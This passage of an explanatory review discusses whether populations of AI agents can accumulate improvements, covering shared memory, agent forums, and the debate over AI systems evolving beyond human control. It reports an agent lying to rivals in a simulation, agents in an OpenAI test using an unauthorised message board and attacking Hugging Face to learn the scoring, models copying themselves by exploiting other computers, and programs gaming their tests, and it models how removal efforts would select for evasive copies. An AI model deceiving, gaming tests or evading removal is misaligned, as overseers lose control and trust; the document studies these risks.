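| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

In the standard set-up, the models produced more recognisable images than random choice did, but hardly any more visual variety. They kept branching from the same few images and often published the same image, or slight variations of it, dozens of times. When the models could choose when to publish, they published quickly and stopped, so the researchers imposed 20 rounds. People took larger steps between published images and ended with sharper ones.

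More memory did not reliably help. Agents that could see only the current set of images published the most duplicates. Seeing one earlier turn helped, but agents that saw ten earlier turns had even lower visual variety (0.512) and filled several archives with near-identical soda cans. In *TerraLingua*, too, populations died out sooner when agents could see more of their past.

Giving the agents 1,000 different personalities through short descriptions in their prompts raised the variety of content to the human level. However, 10% to 20% of the images in such archives were noisy patterns that people could not interpret. Earle and colleagues suspect that these patterns work like adversarial images, which cause a model to detect something that isn't there. If so, the score overstates what the agents achieved.

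These results may not hold for later models, but newer models do not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro produced worse archives than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Duplicates would matter less if a program removed them, as MAP-Elites does, but here every published image stayed in the archive. Before branching, an agent saw 100 images: 20 each from the top-rated, the best new, the most branched and the latest, plus 20 at random. In an archive of 2,000, the random 20 would be drawn from the 1,920 images outside the first four groups, so each of those images would have about a 1% chance of appearing per session. If the archive stayed the same size, each would have about a 65% chance of appearing at least once in 100 sessions. An overlooked stepping stone could therefore reappear, but an agent would still have to choose it over its usual favourites.

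### Finding records and knowing whom to trust

On the open internet, agents also find records that strangers have written for their own purposes. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents there for about twelve weeks. Each agent had its own memory, paid its running costs from a budget, and rewrote the files that its next session would read. The agents ran on several base models and had no assigned task beyond keeping themselves going.

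When one agent exposed a fraudulent job marketplace, the others received the warning and did not have to discover the fraud themselves. Another agent accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. The agents then began to record how far they trusted each contact. They also built a system for signing one another's memory records, which can confirm who vouched for a record but not that the record is correct.

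The agents' first income was $5, from a stranger who bought a book of one agent's essays. None earned enough to cover its costs, and from May the researchers paid for their upkeep. Masumori and colleagues call the project a proof of concept. The researchers also repaired faults, added tools and rewrote the agents' instructions, so nobody can separate the effect of the agents' records from that of this help.

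They also ran a small test of two ways an agent can search its own past. When the agent followed links between related notes, a model rated its answers 2.53 out of 3 for relevance, and each question used about 700 tokens (pieces of text). When it read an index of the whole memory, its answers scored 2.36 and each question used about 20,000 tokens. The test had only twelve questions, so the difference in relevance means little, but the number of tokens needed to read the full index grows with every record added. If a thousand agents all wrote to one store, the index would become impractical to read in full sooner.

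Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is much larger. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) collected 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments from the forum's first six months. Agents can read posts by agents they have never interacted with, so the forum could in principle work as a shared store.

So far there is little sign that the records on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, help later agents improve. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that in the forum's first weeks, agents barely changed what they wrote in response to votes or to the agents they talked with. No account stayed influential for long. The site kept a record of its discussions, but the agents had no shared memory of who or what had mattered, and some of the influential figures they referred to did not exist. In data to the end of July, exchanges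 were still mostly one-way, with far fewer back-and-forth conversations than on Reddit. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) considers two explanations: the agents may be producing a thin imitation of human forums, or their social behaviour may take a form quite different from ours.

Replies are an imperfect measure of learning, because an agent can use a post without replying to it. A better study would follow a useful technique from the post that introduced it to the agents that adopted it, and check whether those agents improved.

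Votes could help agents find good posts, but *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top tenth of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. A useful post that gets no early votes could be as hard to find as an unrated picture in Picbreeder. Other posts are harmful. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identified 74 classes of malicious activity on the forum and described two spam campaigns. An agent that followed any instructions it read there could end up worse than one that read no posts.

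### Removing errors

In *TerraLingua*, any agent that reached a text could correct or destroy it, and could destroy a true text as easily as a false one. To fix or remove a bad record, an agent first had to know that it was wrong. One agent wrote that food was scarce in the south, and its private reasoning shows that it wanted to keep others away. Another agent could have exposed the lie only by going south, which the warning discouraged.

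A correction written as a separate text may never reach the agents that read the original. In one run, a text told everyone to disregard an earlier alert about food, but an agent had to come across both texts to learn that they conflicted.

Errors become harder to remove once other agents have built on them. If three survival guides repeat a false warning from an earlier text, destroying that text leaves the warning in all three guides. Someone with a record of which texts drew on which could trace the copies and correct them. In this world, only the outside observer had such a record, which it compiled after the run ended.

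## Self-copying AI agents outside anyone's control

The agents on Moltbook and in *OpenLife* could build on what others had written, but people started them and kept their computers running. If an agent could start working copies of itself and pay to keep them running, no one would need to decide which versions continue. Researchers have no uncontrolled population of such agents to study, so arguments about them rely on biology, digital evolution and a few tests of self-copying.

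### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, a paper in *PNAS* (April 2026) by virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, AI researcher Luc Steels and theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry, sets out the case for concern. It defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. The abstract, which The Living Library reprints, describes two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Self-copying programs then reliably develop cheating, parasitism and deception, as they did in Tierra.

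The April paper suggests that the Darwin Gödel Machine is becoming more like an ecosystem, because its agents also get better at writing code for their successors. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry calls the process breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents reproduce. Boudry's description fits the design better, because the agents could not change the rules for picking parents.

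The three researchers also worry about people breeding AI systems. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that farmers have bred animals for traits that don't affect human control, while developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might help them escape that control. Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control. But unlike a chess program, which can only choose moves, a coding agent can run commands on the computer that is supposed to contain it.

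Evolution could also be faster in software than in nature, and The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists several of the paper's reasons. An AI system can pass on what it has learned, and people or programs can merge two models or move a small add-on between models. A system could also search public code for a function it lacks, which Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares to bacteria picking up genes from their neighbours.

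### Domesticated or feral

The debate goes back to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), in which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition among companies and governments would subject AI systems to natural selection. According to Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, he relied on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- Individuals differ.
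- Their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce.
- Offspring inherit those differences.

Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet all three conditions and that selection will therefore favour deceptive and power-seeking ones, since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Boudry and Friederich point out that dogs meet the conditions too, yet people have bred many of them to be gentle and obedient, so the outcome depends on who does the selecting. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for advanced systems that reproduce without supervision and compete over many generations.

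The April paper objects that nobody centrally controls AI systems even now. Anyone can copy and modify an openly available model. Online platforms may then favour versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour versions that are good at attacks. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, but with many breeders. Medieval crop varieties and dog breeds came from the separate, often unconscious choices of thousands of people.

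In July 2026 *PNAS* published *Domesticated, not feral*, a short version of Boudry's case, and a response, *Reply to Boudry*. In the response, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this carries some risk but notes that animal breeders also worked for millennia without understanding what was going on inside the animals.

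This dispute is mainly about whether AI systems will become selfish, not whether they will become more capable. Boudry and Friederich say natural selection "loses traction" when AI systems share improvements widely or make large, planned changes. But sharing and planning could speed up improvement, so a population might get better at its work even if it is a poor example of Darwinian evolution.

The Avida populations that were rewarded only for EQU met all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet none of them evolved it. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) suggests that regulators look for five things in a system of agents: self-copying, changes that persist, ways of producing new variants, selection pressure, and access to outside tools or services. These are sensible warning signs that a population could evolve, but none of them protects variety or brings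 back old versions, so a system could have all five and still stop improving.

### The argument that gains will not accumulate

A sceptic about the thousand scattered copies could argue as follows:

1. Improvement accumulates only if past variants survive, good ones stand out, variety lasts, and old variants can become parents again.
2. Nobody does these four jobs for scattered copies.
3. Their gains will therefore not accumulate.

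The first premise is roughly right, though not every population needs all four jobs done well. Lenski's bacteria, for example, kept adapting for decades even though they could not bring back a lost type.

The second premise is weaker. Even if no person does the jobs, something else might, and then the conclusion wouldn't follow. Nobody managed the bacteria's gains, for example, but each cell carried its own lineage's useful mutations. Four things might do the jobs for scattered agents: parent agents that keep running, local archives, public stores of code and models, and agents that judge their own edits.

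### Keeping old versions and going back to them

Keeping old versions is probably the easiest job. A parent that keeps running after copying itself is already a backup, and storing its files costs much less than running it. Agents could also keep local archives, as the robots in Hart's swarm did. If each of three machines has a 10% chance of failing in a given month, a version stored on all three has a 0.1% chance of being lost that month. This assumes the machines fail independently, which they wouldn't if one company hosted all three and closed the account.

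Public code sites usually keep a project's earlier versions as well as the latest one. An agent that published its code there could recover a version from months earlier, and so could agents that had no contact with it. But such a site is a central archive, even if nobody set it up for that purpose. If scattered copies improved by using it, that would show that agents can improve without a curator, but they would still be relying on a central archive.

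Returning to an old version is harder than storing it, because the agent has to choose the right one. If its latest edit crashes, it can go back one step. If its work has slowly got worse over fifty edits, it needs a record of how well each version performed. Even with an accurate record, it could choose the wrong version, because a version that performed badly may still be a stepping stone to better ones.

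### What survival rewards

Without tests, the only remaining signal of skill is which copies last and which disappear. How well survival reflects skill depends on why copies disappear. An agent could outlast a better one because it runs on a more reliable machine. Boudry and Friederich note that evolution is less typically Darwinian when success depends more on accident than on an individual's own traits.

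Suppose there are 1,000 machines with one copy each. Each month 10% of the ordinary copies disappear, and new copies of the survivors fill the empty machines. One copy then makes a useful edit. The table gives the chance that the edit avoids dying out early and, if it survives, the typical time until half of the machines have it.

| Effect of the edit | Chance of lasting | Time to reach half the machines |
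|---|---|---|
| Monthly risk of loss falls from 10% to 9% | About 10% | About 40 years |
| Monthly risk of loss falls from 10% to 5% | About 50% | About 10 years |
| The agent makes copies twice as often | About 50% | About 6 years |

The first row might describe an agent that has become noticeably better at its job, so people delete it slightly less often. It would probably vanish, and if it survived, it would take decades to spread. The edit in the last row spreads much faster and doesn't have to improve the agent's work at all. All the times depend on the turnover rate. If 10% of copies disappeared each day instead of each month, 40 years would become about 16 months.

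Attempts to remove the copies would produce a much stronger signal. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 copies are good at avoiding detection. Each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, and the survivors then multiply until the population is back to its old size. The evasive share would rise from 0.1% to about 5% after the first clean-up, 71% after the second and 99% after the third. The April paper makes the same point with antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria unless they kill all the bacteria. Boudry agrees with this part of the argument.

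So evasion is the ability most likely to accumulate without any tests. Defenders might even make each step easier to reach, because every improvement in their methods would give the surviving copies a slightly harder problem, as POET's new courses did for its walkers. This process would end if a defence caught every copy, because none would be left to learn from it.

Survival is a better guide to skill when people choose which copies to keep. Thousands of users who each delete the agents that waste their time would act as breeders, like the farmers and dog owners in Boudry's example. They would also want different things from their agents, which would help preserve variety. But these copies would still be under human control. A copy that ran itself and paid its own bills would need to satisfy only its paying customers.

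### Agents that judge their own edits

Agents don't have to wait to see which copies survive to tell good edits from bad ones. Boudry and Friederich suggest that advanced systems beyond human control might plan their own evolution and choose which features to keep. This is the best reply to the second premise, because a single agent could save a version, test a change and undo it. Rana and Singh mention Continual Harness, a recent system in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run.

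But good tests are expensive. The next table shows roughly how many tasks each version would have to attempt for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement at the usual 5% significance level, if the old version solves half of them. The costs are based on the price of the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests.

| New version solves | Tasks needed per version | Cost per version at $350 for 60 tasks |
|---|---|---|
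| 70% | 90 | $525 |
| 60% | 385 | $2,250 |
| 55% | 1,560 | $9,100 |

Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce these numbers, and the price comes from a 2025 experiment. Even so, an agent that has to cover its own costs could rarely afford to check for small gains. It might keep every edit that doesn't break anything, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it ran without its archive.

A thousand copies could share the work. If each tried the new version on two tasks and reported the results, they would have 2,000 results between them, enough to detect the smallest improvement in the table. No agent would need to see the whole archive, but the tasks would have to be comparable, and the agents would need a reason to believe one another's reports.

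An agent can also pass its test without getting better. *The artificial life lesson* describes two such failures in GenProg, a system that evolves programs. One program deleted a file the test relied on, and every program then got a perfect score. Another program met a test's limit on processor use by sleeping forever. Agents that write their own tests could make the same mistake without intending to cheat. A test they cannot edit would help, but somebody or something would have to protect it.

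### Copies of one model and code from strangers

Copies of one base model may also miss the same improvements. Suppose the base model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of generating a useful edit on each attempt. If a thousand copies each try ten times, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds it. If the base model would never generate that edit, even a million copies won't find it, though a copy that switched to another base model might.

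Borrowed code can fill such gaps, because it may come from people or from agents with other base models, but it also brings in faults. If 2% of the pieces that pass an agent's checks are still harmful, an agent that borrows 50 has only a 36% chance of picking up no harmful ones. Bacteria that take up genes run a similar risk, but agents could also face code designed to trick them. Someone who knew how the agents chose code could write a useful program with a harmful part that acts only later.

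Agents could respond by accepting code only from sources they already trust. This would keep out many attacks, but also unfamiliar ideas. And if most copies trusted the same few sources, one compromised source could affect them all.

### Better base models from outside

The copies could become more capable without evolving. Most of an agent's ability comes from its base model, which a company trains, tests and releases. If a thousand agents switch to a better model, they may all improve at once. An observer who checked only once a year might wrongly conclude that the agents had improved by editing themselves.

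Boudry and Friederich similarly say that people built GPT-5, and that it did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself. In this case the developer takes the place of the archive. It keeps earlier models, runs the tests and decides which version to release, and the agents use that version.

An agent's edits to itself can also increase how much it gains from a new base model. Zhang and colleagues' evolved coding agent gained almost ten points on SWE-bench when they gave it a newer base model, but the simple agent they started with gained nothing. The newer model seems to have helped only when the agent had better tools.

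To separate the two causes, researchers could test the original code and the latest code, each with both the old base model and the new one. If the latest code did no better than the original with either model, the copies' edits would have added nothing. If it did better with both, the edits would have helped, though researchers would still have to show that later edits depended on earlier ones.

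If a company withdraws access to its model, every copy of the agent that uses that model over the internet would stop working at once. Copies that run a freely downloadable model avoid this problem but need powerful hardware of their own. A model update can also make old edits useless, for example if the new model already does what complicated instructions were meant to achieve.

### The message board of July 2026

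METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described agents sharing information during a July test of hacking ability at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, almost 60 per agent on average, on a board that nobody had authorised.

Nobody had given these agents a shared store, so this is good evidence that agents can start to pool information without being told to. It also weakens the assumption that copies on separate machines will stay isolated from each other. With a thousand copies, too much contact may be a greater danger than too little, as in the fully connected groups in the remedy game.

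However, the board provides no evidence about improvement over generations. People started the test the agents were taking part in and supplied the models and computers. Some messages may have helped agents with their current task, but a count of messages cannot show that later versions built on earlier ones.

During the test, many of the agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR judged that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. Such cooperation could raise a score without making any agent better at the work the score was meant to measure.

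A commenter on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* called the attack an example of functional self-preservation and replication. Starting extra processes to finish a task can look like reproduction, but those processes would count as a lineage only if they passed their changes on to later ones and the changes affected which processes lasted.

### Can agents copy and support themselves?

The evidence on self-copying had strengthened by 2 July 2026. Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, cite a 2025 preprint in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and a 2026 preprint in which language models made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They say this is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but could allow a move to the ecosystem scenario.

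Their April paper had been more cautious. According to The Brighter Side of News, it said that known agents could not fully replicate themselves and that people still maintained them. This may be compatible with their later statement if full replication includes staying alive afterwards. An agent can pass a copying test once the new copy runs, but to keep a population going, the copy must also find and pay for computing power, recover from faults, avoid removal and copy itself.

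*OpenLife* tested part of this in real conditions in 2026, and its agents needed the researchers' money and repairs to keep going. The test was small, and stronger models might do better. But neither *OpenLife* nor the work that Müller and colleagues cite shows a population that supports itself, let alone one that also improves.

Agents might be especially bad at surviving on their own because people have selected them for other things. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can make a species less able to thrive in the wild. Yet many domesticated species have established feral populations, so this handicap would not guarantee that agents fail.

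Computer viruses are the closest existing comparison. They have copied themselves from machine to machine for decades, but Boudry and Friederich consider most of them a marginal case of evolution because their copies do not vary. Some viruses do alter their own code to avoid detection. Boudry expects feral agents to end up in a similar arms race, in which defenders catch up before an attack can spread everywhere.

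The history of viruses shows that self-copying alone doesn't lead to steady improvement, but it is weaker evidence about agents that can read their own code, plan a change and test it. Boudry thinks a drive for self-preservation would take thousands or even millions of generations of blind selection to evolve. At one generation a day, a thousand generations would take less than three years and a million about 2,700 years. Agents that planned their changes might need far fewer generations, if they could tell which changes had worked.
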